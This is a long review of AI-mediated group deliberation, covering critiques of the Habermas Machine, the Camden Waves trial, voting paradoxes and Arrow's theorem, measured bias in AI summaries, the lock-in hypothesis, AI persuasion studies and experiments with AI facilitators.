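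In *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to calling the process deliberation. He thinks people discover the values behind one another's positions through the friction that the machine avoids. He also points out that the 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement but did not test whether participants came to trust, respect or understand their opponents any better. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, though participants might have gained some respect for the other side by reading a good summary of its case.

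### The values Palomo Hernández finds in the design

In the 2024 paper, Palomo Hernández finds that the designers assume good deliberation is efficient, fair and scalable, and he thinks they wrongly treat their definitions of these values as neutral. The process is quick partly because it leaves out the stages in which people argue. It can grow by adding more individuals, but it gives no role to the parties, unions and associations that connect a small group's discussion with the wider public.

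On fairness, he objects that the machine is designed to satisfy people's preferences, when deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. He calls its approach utilitarian, a label that fits the 2024 version less well than its 2022 predecessor, which could average people's scores. But his wider objection applies to both versions, because both search for a text that suits opinions people have already written down.

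People did change their minds in the experiments, though. Palomo Hernández replies that a machine's proposal changed their minds and that no argument between equals took place. The 2024 results partly support him, because reading one another's opinions alone did not bring people closer together. But statements by human mediators seemed to do so, so the effect may have little to do with machines. None of the groups argued face to face, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would have changed people's minds more, or for better reasons.

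Palomo Hernández is also concerned about who sets the agenda. The designers' example questions ranged from whether horoscopes are good for people to whether the government should "further increase taxes for corporations". The word "further" suggests that taxes have already gone up a lot. A model that imitates such examples will mostly produce questions people already argue about, and may never produce one about something everyone takes for granted. He concedes, however, that writing the questions is not really part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own.

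His harshest criticism is that people have little left to do. By his count they act four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and otherwise supply material for a process that runs without them. He leaves out their final choice between the first winning statement and the revised one. He also claims that the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement. This seems slightly wrong, because many groups were still divided after the sessions, yet each had a winning statement. That may be a worse fault than the one he describes, since a reader who sees only the winning text can't tell whether the group agreed.

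Palomo Hernández worked from DeepMind's publications because the company had not released the tool, and he says researchers still need to study it in use.

### Whether an optimised agreement has authority

Critics first argue that a text does not gain authority over people just because a program found that they would all accept it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and worries about its effect on people's practical autonomy. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, describe the result as "deliberation without citizens". They cite the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who argues that democratic decisions are legitimate because the people authorised them, regardless of how good the decisions are.

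Supporters of AI mediation can reply that human assemblies depend on intermediaries too. At the European Union's citizens' panels, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed, facilitators summarised what people said and sorted it into a database. The organisers' team then pooled the groups' proposals and put together the final set for the vote. Participants could at least argue with one another, but other people still wrote much of what they voted on. Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation, although he thinks the machine makes the problems worse.

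Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, recalls Ireland's citizens' assembly of the 2010s, whose 99 randomly chosen members recommended changes to the law on abortion. Around 66 per cent of voters then approved them. Most of those voters had never spoken to any of the members. The recommendations became binding because the public could debate them and vote them down, which suggests that a draft can get its authority from this process. A machine's draft could go through it too.

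The claim about authority is right if a council lets the winning text take effect automatically, but much weaker if residents debate the text and then vote on it. Residents would need to be able to reject every draft. Participants in the experiments could criticise a draft and rank it last, but ranking did not let them reject all the drafts, so a council would have to add "none of these" to the ballot. It would also have to make sure that the debate took place. Sætra fears that people who think a machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically, which could make the vote a formality.

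### Practice in self-government

The second claim is about what taking part does to people, so even a perfect draft backed by a fair vote would not answer it. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes two purposes of civic life. One is to aggregate preferences, which means collecting what citizens want and turning it into decisions. The other is to form citizens who can govern themselves.

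Ancient Athens is the essay's main example of the second purpose. The Assembly met about 40 times a year, and a lottery filled the Council of Five Hundred, on which most male citizens served for a year. A few professional administrators could have decided everything faster. Aristotle thought that people become just by repeatedly doing just things, and the Athenians learned to govern by taking turns at it. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar case for the American jury. He thought that juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but that serving on one taught people to take responsibility for their actions.

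An AI that drafts the residents' agreement takes over the part of the work that would teach them most. John Stuart Mill hoped that public duties would make a private citizen "weigh interests not his own". In the Habermas Machine, the software does that weighing. A speaker in a talk archived on SayIt compares having digital copies of people deliberate to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The software the speaker described is closer to the personal agents on HABERMOLT than to the published Habermas Machine. The comparison suits those agents well, because their users don't even have to write an opinion.

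How much people lose depends on what the AI replaces. Most people now have no regular part in public deliberation, and the Cosmos Institute itself says few of us would credit today's institutions with sharpening our ability to govern ourselves. If a council uses the AI in place of an online survey, residents lose no practice in deliberating and may gain a little from having to give reasons. They do lose that practice when the AI replaces a residents' meeting or a jury, and a better draft can't make up for it.

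The case that participation improves people also rests more on history than on measurement. In Athens, only the 10 to 12 per cent of residents with political rights could take part. Practice did not reliably make them wise judges either, since the same Assembly voted to slaughter the population of Mytilene. Participation may still improve people, but the essay does not estimate how much practice they need. It proposes a modest role for AI, which can help neighbours find one another or put a planning document into plain language, but the neighbours must do the rest themselves.

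### What Camden's online discussions kept and lost

A British trial called Waves has tested how much human contact remains when deliberation moves online. The think tank Demos ran it with partners including Camden Council in London. New Local (2025), another partner, says the trial aimed to make it easier, quicker and cheaper to gather views and reach consensus. The local project, a conversation about adult social care, ran from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026, according to Camden Council.

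In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a member of the team describes the first two of the project's four phases. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, met for three online sessions. They used Zoom and a discussion platform called PSi, and for part of the time they could hear but not see one another.

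The participants bonded, and their feedback was very positive. Starting with the cameras on seemed to matter, because people could remember who was speaking once the video was off. Several said they would have preferred to keep the video on. Hiding their faces did not seem to be why people spoke up.

The organisers also let small groups run their own discussions, with software that prompted anyone who had not spoken. This approach is appealing because the number of trained facilitators limits how many groups can meet at once. Some groups were silent at first, then improved. People moved between virtual tables and brought ideas from one to the next without being asked. Across the sessions, 83 to 93 per cent of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views.

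That figure can include people who had an opportunity to speak but didn't take it. One participant reported that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several found the discussions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the Demos writer thinks a trained facilitator would rarely let a conversation dry up so soon.

These are an organiser's observations, and the account includes no measure of trust between participants and no comparison with a group meeting in person. They do suggest that strangers can form relationships online if they can see and hear one another, which is impossible when people write separately to a machine. Participants in these sessions argued with one another directly, and the software mostly hosted the meetings and did some of the prompting.

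Small-group deliberation is still hard to extend to large numbers of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI synthesis to bring tens of thousands of people into consultations that keep the structure of small-group deliberation. In the first two phases in Camden, about one participant in thirty joined a small group, and the others answered a question. Even so, Camden Council reports that many participants had never been involved in its decisions before. Without Waves, these people would probably have had no say.

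### Conflicts that should stay open

The third claim is that looking for common ground hides disagreements that should stay visible in politics. Wichers bases this on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If so, no text can reconcile them, and democracy has to manage the conflict, partly by letting people who lose a decision keep opposing it and try to reverse it later. Wichers argues that building a system to maximise agreement makes agreement the goal before anyone has voted on whether it should be.

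Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements, which organise people with a shared goal to fight for it in public. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue similarly that schemes that choose deliberators by lot assume that participants are disinterested individuals who exchange arguments. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which good institutions can moderate but won't replace with debate. In the courtyard case, tenants who wanted lower service charges might get further by organising against the landlord than by agreeing on a paragraph with him.

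Wichers goes too far in thinking that better training or a better objective cannot solve the problem, because a system can also search for disagreement. Fish and colleagues' abortion slate, for instance, showed the conflict plainly. Zaghouani proposes that every draft must include a line naming the value conflicts that remain, but has not tested this rule. Someone still has to choose what such systems look for, but a council can make that choice in public.

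Wichers's best example also uses AI. Before Japan's lower house election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai put a chatbot online that answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Most other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. The exchanges helped the party see that a significant minority of voters had doubts about the cut, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. Team Mirai chose to represent them, but it still had to defend that position to voters, who could have rejected it. It won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote.

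The claim is therefore a convincing argument against publishing one agreed statement as if it were the whole of public opinion. It is a less convincing argument for giving up on agreement, because many conflicts need a decision, and leaving them open favours whoever likes things as they are. While the twelve households argue about the courtyard, the nurse keeps her quiet and the teacher keeps his tree, but the children have nowhere to play.

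## The case that no mediator is neutral

A mediator with no opinion about playgrounds can still affect whether the courtyard gets one. If she lets the twelve households talk until they all agree, nothing changes in the meantime, which suits the nurse and the teacher. If she sets a deadline and then calls a vote, the families have a better chance. Critics who say that no mediator is neutral have choices like this in mind, where any decision about timing will help somebody. Their argument applies to people as well as software and doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

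### Where the choices enter

Somebody must first decide whom to invite to the mediation. If each household sends one person, a couple with three children has as much say as someone who lives alone. If every adult takes part, the couple has twice as much say. The people in the next building have no say under either arrangement.

Someone also has to word the question. "Where should the playground go?" assumes there will be one, while with "How should we repair the courtyard?" the families have to argue for adding one. Both questions sound harmless, but the same residents could answer both honestly and end up with different plans.

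The mediator then decides which drafts to show, and might leave out a popular one, such as mending the paving and saving the rest of the money. The rule for picking a winner can also change the outcome, as when three bargaining rules gave the family and the nurse three different plans.

A mediator's designers also have to choose when it stops. In the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, dissenters' share of the text grew after the round of criticism, so stopping one round earlier would have left them with less. A third round might have moved the text again, in either direction.

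### Three residents and three drafts

A mediator can sometimes choose the winner just by setting the order of the votes. Suppose three residents rank drafts X, Y and Z like this.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer draft X to draft Y, residents 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and residents 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each draft therefore loses to one other draft by two votes to one. The chair puts two drafts to a vote, then puts the winner against the third.

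| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |

The draft the chair leaves until last always wins, so a chair who wants Z only has to suggest that the meeting deal with X and Y first.

Residents who foresee this can vote tactically, but the order of the votes still decides the result. Suppose the chair holds back Z until the second vote. Resident 1 knows that X would lose to Z but Y would beat it. X is her favourite, but she prefers Y to Z, so she votes for Y in the first round, and Y then beats Z. If everyone reasons this way, the winner is always the draft that beats the one held back, so a chair who knows the rankings can still get any of the three.

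The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares all the drafts at once, so nobody can manipulate the result through the order of comparisons. But every victory here is equally strong, so the method returns a three-way tie and somebody has to decide how to break it. Drawing lots would treat the drafts equally, but a program that takes the first draft on its list would favour whichever one the model wrote first.

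Only certain combinations of rankings produce a circle like this. In many groups, one draft beats each of the others and so wins whatever the order of the votes.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't show

A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely, because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow first published in 1950. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, and a rule has to turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. A circle such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X does not count as consistent. Arrow proved that no rule can then meet all three of these conditions:

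- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Voting on the drafts two at a time meets all three conditions but can produce a circle. The Schulze method always produces a ranking, apart from ties, but it breaks the second condition. In the earlier example with twelve households, draft A (afternoon ball games) won, even though draft C (only a bicycle shed) beat it by 7 to 5 in a direct contest. If every household moved draft B (the small playground) to the bottom of its ranking but kept A and C in the same order, C would beat both other drafts and win. So the choice between ball games and a bicycle shed depends on how households rank a playground that loses in both cases. C would also have won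 if the AI had never written draft B.

The theorem shows that anyone designing a rule for ranking three or more drafts has to give something up, and the residents might want to decide what that is themselves. But it does not show that every rule favours particular people, since the Schulze method treats all voters equally and all drafts equally.

The theorem still leaves room for group decisions that aren't arbitrary. If the residents disagree only about when ball games should end, and each of them likes a time less the further it is from their favourite, no other time can beat the middle favourite in a majority vote. The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings, so a rule that adds up scores can avoid it, but that brings back the problem of comparing one person's points with another's. And the theorem applies equally to an AI and to a chair who counts raised hands, so it gives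 no reason to prefer one to the other.

### How a model's assumptions get into the text

A language model adds its own assumptions to what it drafts, because it tends to reproduce what is common in its training text. If most planning documents in that text describe trees as an amenity, the model will probably describe the lime tree that way too.

Developers usually train the model further by having people compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. If those people like a calm, balanced tone, the model will learn to write calmly even about something that a resident finds outrageous. IFIT's *Values in Conflict* (2026), a commentary from an institute that works on conflict and polarisation, points out that some cultures prize formality and others warmth, and that neither is better. A model trained to have "good values" could have absorbed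 one side of such a difference. IFIT proposes scoring models on whether they can describe their own value assumptions and explain how their answers would change under different ones. The scoring scheme is still a draft and has no results yet.

The council or company that runs the mediator then adds its own instructions, like the ones on HABERMOLT that tell agents to state a clear position. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles that people give language models when making decisions. They tested different roles on clinical cases and found that the choice of role could change both the model's output and the resulting decision. Diagnosing a patient differs greatly from planning a courtyard, but a model told to build consensus would probably also write different drafts from one told to look for objections.

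Language models also tend towards familiar wording, because they generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The teacher wrote that nobody has the right to cut down the lime tree. A model might rewrite this as "residents value the courtyard's greenery". Few people would object to that sentence, but it replaces a prohibition with a preference, which other residents' preferences can outweigh.

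### Measured skew in summaries

Outsiders can rarely trace a phrase back to one of these causes, but they can measure the output. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model tried to reconstruct from each summary what each speaker had said, and a program scored how close in meaning each reconstruction was to the original speech. The score fell if a summary left out a speaker's points or credited them to someone else. Three people checked the reconstruction step for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96 per cent of the time.

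A speaker's place in the debate had the largest effect. Most of the models covered speakers in the middle less well, and the two smallest models left many of them out. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce this effect significantly. Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as "position" and "proposal", and then combining the results did help. Speakers of languages with less text online also got poorer coverage, even when the model worked from the official English translation.

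Once the separate summaries had reduced the effect of speaking order, a political lean became visible in one of the small models, Microsoft's Phi-4, which covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Anthropic's two Claude models showed a similar lean. The summaries mainly left out more of what other parties' speakers had said, rather than misreporting it. The cause is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted this comparison for when each person spoke, but left-of-centre speeches might have been easier to summarise. The debates date from 2005 and 2006, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

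*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models' summaries of Americans' written opinions on public questions. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked every participant whether their view differed from most people's. They scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariff policy, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought they were in the minority than for everyone else. On how AI changes life, a more open question, the gap was about 0.02. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

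The researchers also used a program to identify opinions that were unusual in content, such as a claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. These scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the others by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups does not explain the gap. The two definitions of a minority mostly applied to different people, because some participants thought few others shared their view when it was fairly common, and others did not realize their view was rare.

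The scores came from a small model that the researchers had trained on ratings from thousands of people. It agreed with human judges much better than general-purpose models did, but its correlation with them was only about 0.48. A summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave things out, and readers may reasonably want the common views first. The finding is a concern mainly for someone like the teacher, whose objection to felling the tree is unlike anything else the residents wrote. The finding does not directly apply to the Habermas Machine, which worked with much smaller groups.

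### From one draft to a common opinion

A slight bias in mediating a dispute over one courtyard hardly matters to anyone outside it. Critics worry more that a model's way of framing issues could become entrenched if many groups use the same model. The framing would enter their decisions, which would then influence what people think and write. Developers would train the next model on that writing, and it would reproduce the old framing, now with more apparent support.

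The evidence for this sequence is patchy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. It is a forecast that councils and residents' associations will settle on one AI mediator. The studies of summaries found skewed framings, but no group used those summaries to decide anything. The idea that decisions made this way would change wider opinion is conjecture.

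*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the feedback loop between people and AI models mathematically. For example, residents might each use their own rough measurements to estimate how loud a playground would be at the nurse's window. An AI combines their estimates and announces a single figure, and each resident then adjusts their estimate towards it. The residents treat the AI's figure as independent information, although it includes their own earlier estimates. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then combines these overconfident estimates, and the mistake repeats in the next round.

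Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and certain to reach the right one otherwise. With twelve residents, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.29. With 100, anything above 0.1 will do. In practice people may check facts for themselves, and a model may have information that did not come from its users. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far such influences would counteract the loop.

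They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an adviser, played by the same model, which had read everyone's opinions. Some opinions became more hedged, as the pull towards moderate wording would suggest. But on all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that a loop can make opinions uniform without making them moderate. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, who differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

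The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' own messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. It turned downward after each of the three updates they could examine, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are unsure why the drops occurred. The conversations did not involve mediation, so any effect of AI-drafted group decisions on later training data is a guess.

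### What a persuasive model could do

Skewed wording can affect a decision without anyone intending it, but a mediator that tried to change people's minds could have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI can be in text conversations with thousands of people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

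The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

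The models' advantage seems to have come from how much text they produced. They answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

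In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but if the residents vote on the evening they talk to the mediator, they will be deciding before the effect has faded.

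The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade, so the results are evidence that models can persuade people. They don't show that any AI mediator steers a group, which means shifting its decision in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. The Habermas Machine doesn't argue with people one at a time, but a system that interviews each resident would have the opportunity to. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies supplying persuasive models could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models argue for. A company supplying mediators would be in a similar position.

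### Human mediators are biased too

One reply is that human mediators already make all of these choices, and that some favour one side, as the junior mediator in the school dispute did. If an AI is less biased than the mediator a group would otherwise have, the group is better off with the AI, even though the AI isn't neutral.

Critics answer that human biases differ from one mediator to another. Suppose each human mediator shifts the outcome by a random amount, typically 10 points, towards or away from playgrounds. Over 100 courtyards with 100 independent mediators, these shifts mostly cancel out, and the average is typically off by only about 1 point. If all 100 courtyards instead use one AI that leans 3 points towards playgrounds, it is fairer than the typical human in any single courtyard, but the average is off by the full 3 points. Adding more courtyards doesn't reduce that error.

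This is a good argument about a whole city or country, but a weak one for the twelve households, who have only one mediator and no reason to accept a larger bias because it cancels out somewhere else. It also assumes that human mediators' biases are independent, which is doubtful if they have similar training and backgrounds. A shared bias is also easier to look for, since an auditor can test one model thousands of times, and a single correction helps every group that uses it.

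Groups could regain some variety by using models from different companies, but this would not reduce every bias. In the study of parliamentary summaries, the Claude models favoured people who spoke early and the two small models favoured those who spoke late, so a mixture would partly offset these biases. Phi-4 and both Claude models leaned in the same political direction, so mixing those three would not remove that lean.

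## Whether AI mediation improves group decisions or shifts them

Suppose an AI guides the residents' next meeting and everyone goes home happy. The twelve households may have agreed on more than they would have without the AI. They may have made a better decision, because the AI got one of the commuters, a builder, to mention that the new paving will crack without a drain. The shy residents may have spoken as much as the talkative ones, or people may just have enjoyed the evening.

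Agreement, decision quality, fair participation and satisfaction are four different outcomes. Researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about the rest, but a group can agree unanimously on a courtyard design and be happy with it even though the courtyard will flood. Researchers can also measure all four and still miss steering by the AI. If the AI nudged the residents towards the playground, they might be as united and pleased as they would have been with the garden. To detect that, researchers have to compare what many groups decide with and without the AI.

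### Real money for nine charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). Groups of three strangers helped decide how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The two studies had 879 participants, or 846 different people, because about 3 per cent took part twice.

Each group completed three rounds, each with three of the nine charities. Every member first divided a budget among the charities in private. The group then discussed the split by text chat for five minutes, and each member divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donation, so participants had a reason to agree whether or not an AI was present.

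One study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators for 204 participants in 68 groups. Each group worked with all three models, one per round, in random order. The models had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split.

The other study compared facilitation strategies, with 675 participants in 225 groups. Each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one Gemini round, it summarised what people had said. In the other, it followed a list of principles and looked for six problems, such as a member going quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Gemini was instructed in both rounds to stay neutral and add no ideas of its own.

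To measure consensus, Parisi and colleagues used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D₁ / D₂.

D₁ is the average squared difference between two members' allocations to the same charity. D₂ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine allocations. Suppose the three members divide the money 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20. Then D₁ is 133, D₂ is 450 and α is 0.70. The researchers converted α to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100)/4, which gives this group 78. A group in perfect agreement scores 100.

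In the strategy study, the average score rose by 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 points with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 points with the one that followed principles. The differences were not statistically significant. Groups with the principles-based facilitator improved slightly less on average than groups without a facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive.

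The study was large enough to probably detect a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement, which left little for the AI to improve. The result is good evidence that a facilitator adds little when people already agree easily, but it doesn't show much about whether one would help in a dispute like the one over the lime tree.

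### Where the money went

Although the groups agreed about as much with a facilitator as without one, they divided some of the money differently. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the principles-based facilitator than in rounds without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Each charity shared the money with two others, so an average share was about 33 per cent, and a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

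This analysis was exploratory, because the researchers had planned to test consensus and looked at individual charities only afterwards. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference. Both results for the women's fund had p-values below 0.001, which is hard to attribute to the extra chances alone. But the three members of a group give almost the same answer after agreeing on a split, so a test that counted them separately would overstate the certainty of the result. In the study that compared models, Gemini also seemed to increase the share of an animal welfare charity. Every round of that study had a facilitator, so the unfacilitated groups used for comparison presumably came from the other study.

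Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. If one member suggested 50/50/0 and the AI included it in a neat summary, the others might treat it as a serious starting point. This fits their finding that shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more. But the explanation doesn't fully account for why the women's fund lost money on average. Repeating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, unless most of the unusual proposals gave that charity very little.

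The task has no right answer, so nobody can say whether the women's fund got too little with the AI or too much without it. The shift is still a concern because the facilitators were instructed to be neutral and the usual measures of agreement didn't detect it. A facilitator could also shift the courtyard decision by repeating one resident's remark that playgrounds attract teenagers.

### A preference without fairer participation

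Comparing the three rounds at the end of the strategy study, participants tended to prefer those with a facilitator. The most common reason for liking the summaries was that they gave the discussion structure, and the most common reason for liking the principles-based facilitator was its questions. Many people who liked either one also said it made the discussion more inclusive. People who preferred no facilitator often said their group had agreed anyway.

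Participants' ratings after each round did not favor the facilitators. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and the average for feeling heard was 4.5 without one and 4.4 with either kind. Parisi and colleagues write that participants trusted the process more when facilitators shifted outcomes most, but the questions after each round did not cover trust. They acknowledge that the preference at the end may partly reflect the novelty of having an AI in the chat.

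Participation did not become more equal either. The researchers calculated the variance in the number of messages sent by each group's members. This variance averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with the principles-based facilitator, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The principles-based facilitator identified uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite a quiet member in 251 of those cases, though it did not always send a message.

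There was little inequality in participation to remove. With 15 messages from three people, a variance of about 2 means a split between 6–5–4 and 7–5–3. A residents' meeting that two people dominate would be a harder and probably more useful test. Message counts also don't show whether anyone took a quiet person's suggestion seriously.

The AI facilitators wrote a lot themselves. In the comparison of models, Gemini wrote about 539 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote 116. Claude wrote less than half as much as Gemini and left people slightly more room to contribute, yet participants liked it least. If developers choose facilitators based on user preference, they could end up with ones that talk too much.

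### A hiring task with a right answer

A facilitator may be more useful when group members know different things. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 414 people in 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ratings on ten criteria, and the best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone could see the ratings on four criteria, and each member also saw ratings on two others that nobody else could see.

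Psychologists call this a hidden profile because no member alone can be sure of the right answer. The table shows how many exceptional ratings were visible for each candidate.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 sees** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Member 2 sees** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Member 3 sees** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **All ten criteria** | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three members started with a different favourite. Candidate A was the best, but the group could find this out only by sharing what they knew. They chatted for at least five minutes and then voted separately, and each received a bonus if all three chose A.

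A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had an AI that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had an AI that only they could see. After new messages arrived, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or arguing for a rival candidate. The AI sent the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70.

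All three members chose A in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 per cent). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups with the group facilitator (56.5 per cent), and in the same number with private facilitators. Both increases were statistically significant.

Because success required a unanimous vote, this result mixes agreement with accuracy. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous voting can be used to make a rough estimate of each. They imply that 23 groups without an AI facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a group facilitator. Of the unanimous groups, 65 per cent were right without a facilitator, 70 per cent with private facilitators and 68 per cent with a group facilitator.

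So the facilitators mostly increased the number of groups that agreed, and those that agreed were right about as often as before. This is still an improvement, because accuracy among those groups should have fallen if the AI had merely pressed people to settle. Some groups also needed help to act on what they knew. Of the 15 unfacilitated groups in which every member had seen enough to identify A as the best candidate, six still failed to vote for A unanimously.

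There was also some evidence that groups shared more information. Out of six privately held facts about A, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator and 2.3 with the group facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned an average of 1.9, not significantly more than groups without a facilitator. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate. They think their facilitator may have done better because it targeted known causes of failure and intervened only at selected moments.

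The three conditions did not differ in how evenly people participated or how they rated the group's discussion. People rated the group facilitator above the private ones on seven of eight questions, although groups made the same number of correct decisions with either. Some disliked the idea that everyone was getting different messages.

This trial is directly relevant to an AI that guides a live discussion, with two reservations. First, the facilitator didn't have the candidates' ratings, but the group version had a record of which member had information on which criteria, so it could direct questions about teaching to the right person. A mediator in the courtyard would not have the information that one of the commuters is a builder. Second, the members shared a goal because each earned the bonus only if the group was right, whereas the nurse and the family want different things, and either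 may have reason to keep quiet about what they would accept.

### Reflection before the discussion

AI can also help people prepare before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work, study or do community service to keep their Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

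Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot about their views. It asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions not to persuade or praise them. Others spent the same time writing answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then had a ten-minute text discussion without AI.

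The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which draws on Habermas's ideas about good argument. Messages score higher when they give reasons, take counterarguments seriously and look for common ground. For example, "I'm against it" scores low, while a message that accepts that facial recognition has advantages and then proposes searching recordings with a warrant after a crime scores higher.

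Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone brought no detectable improvement over the video and left people with slightly more extreme views.

Among groups whose members disagreed at the start, the chatbot groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the video groups. Groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit from the chatbot. This is encouraging for mediation, since people who already agree rarely need it.

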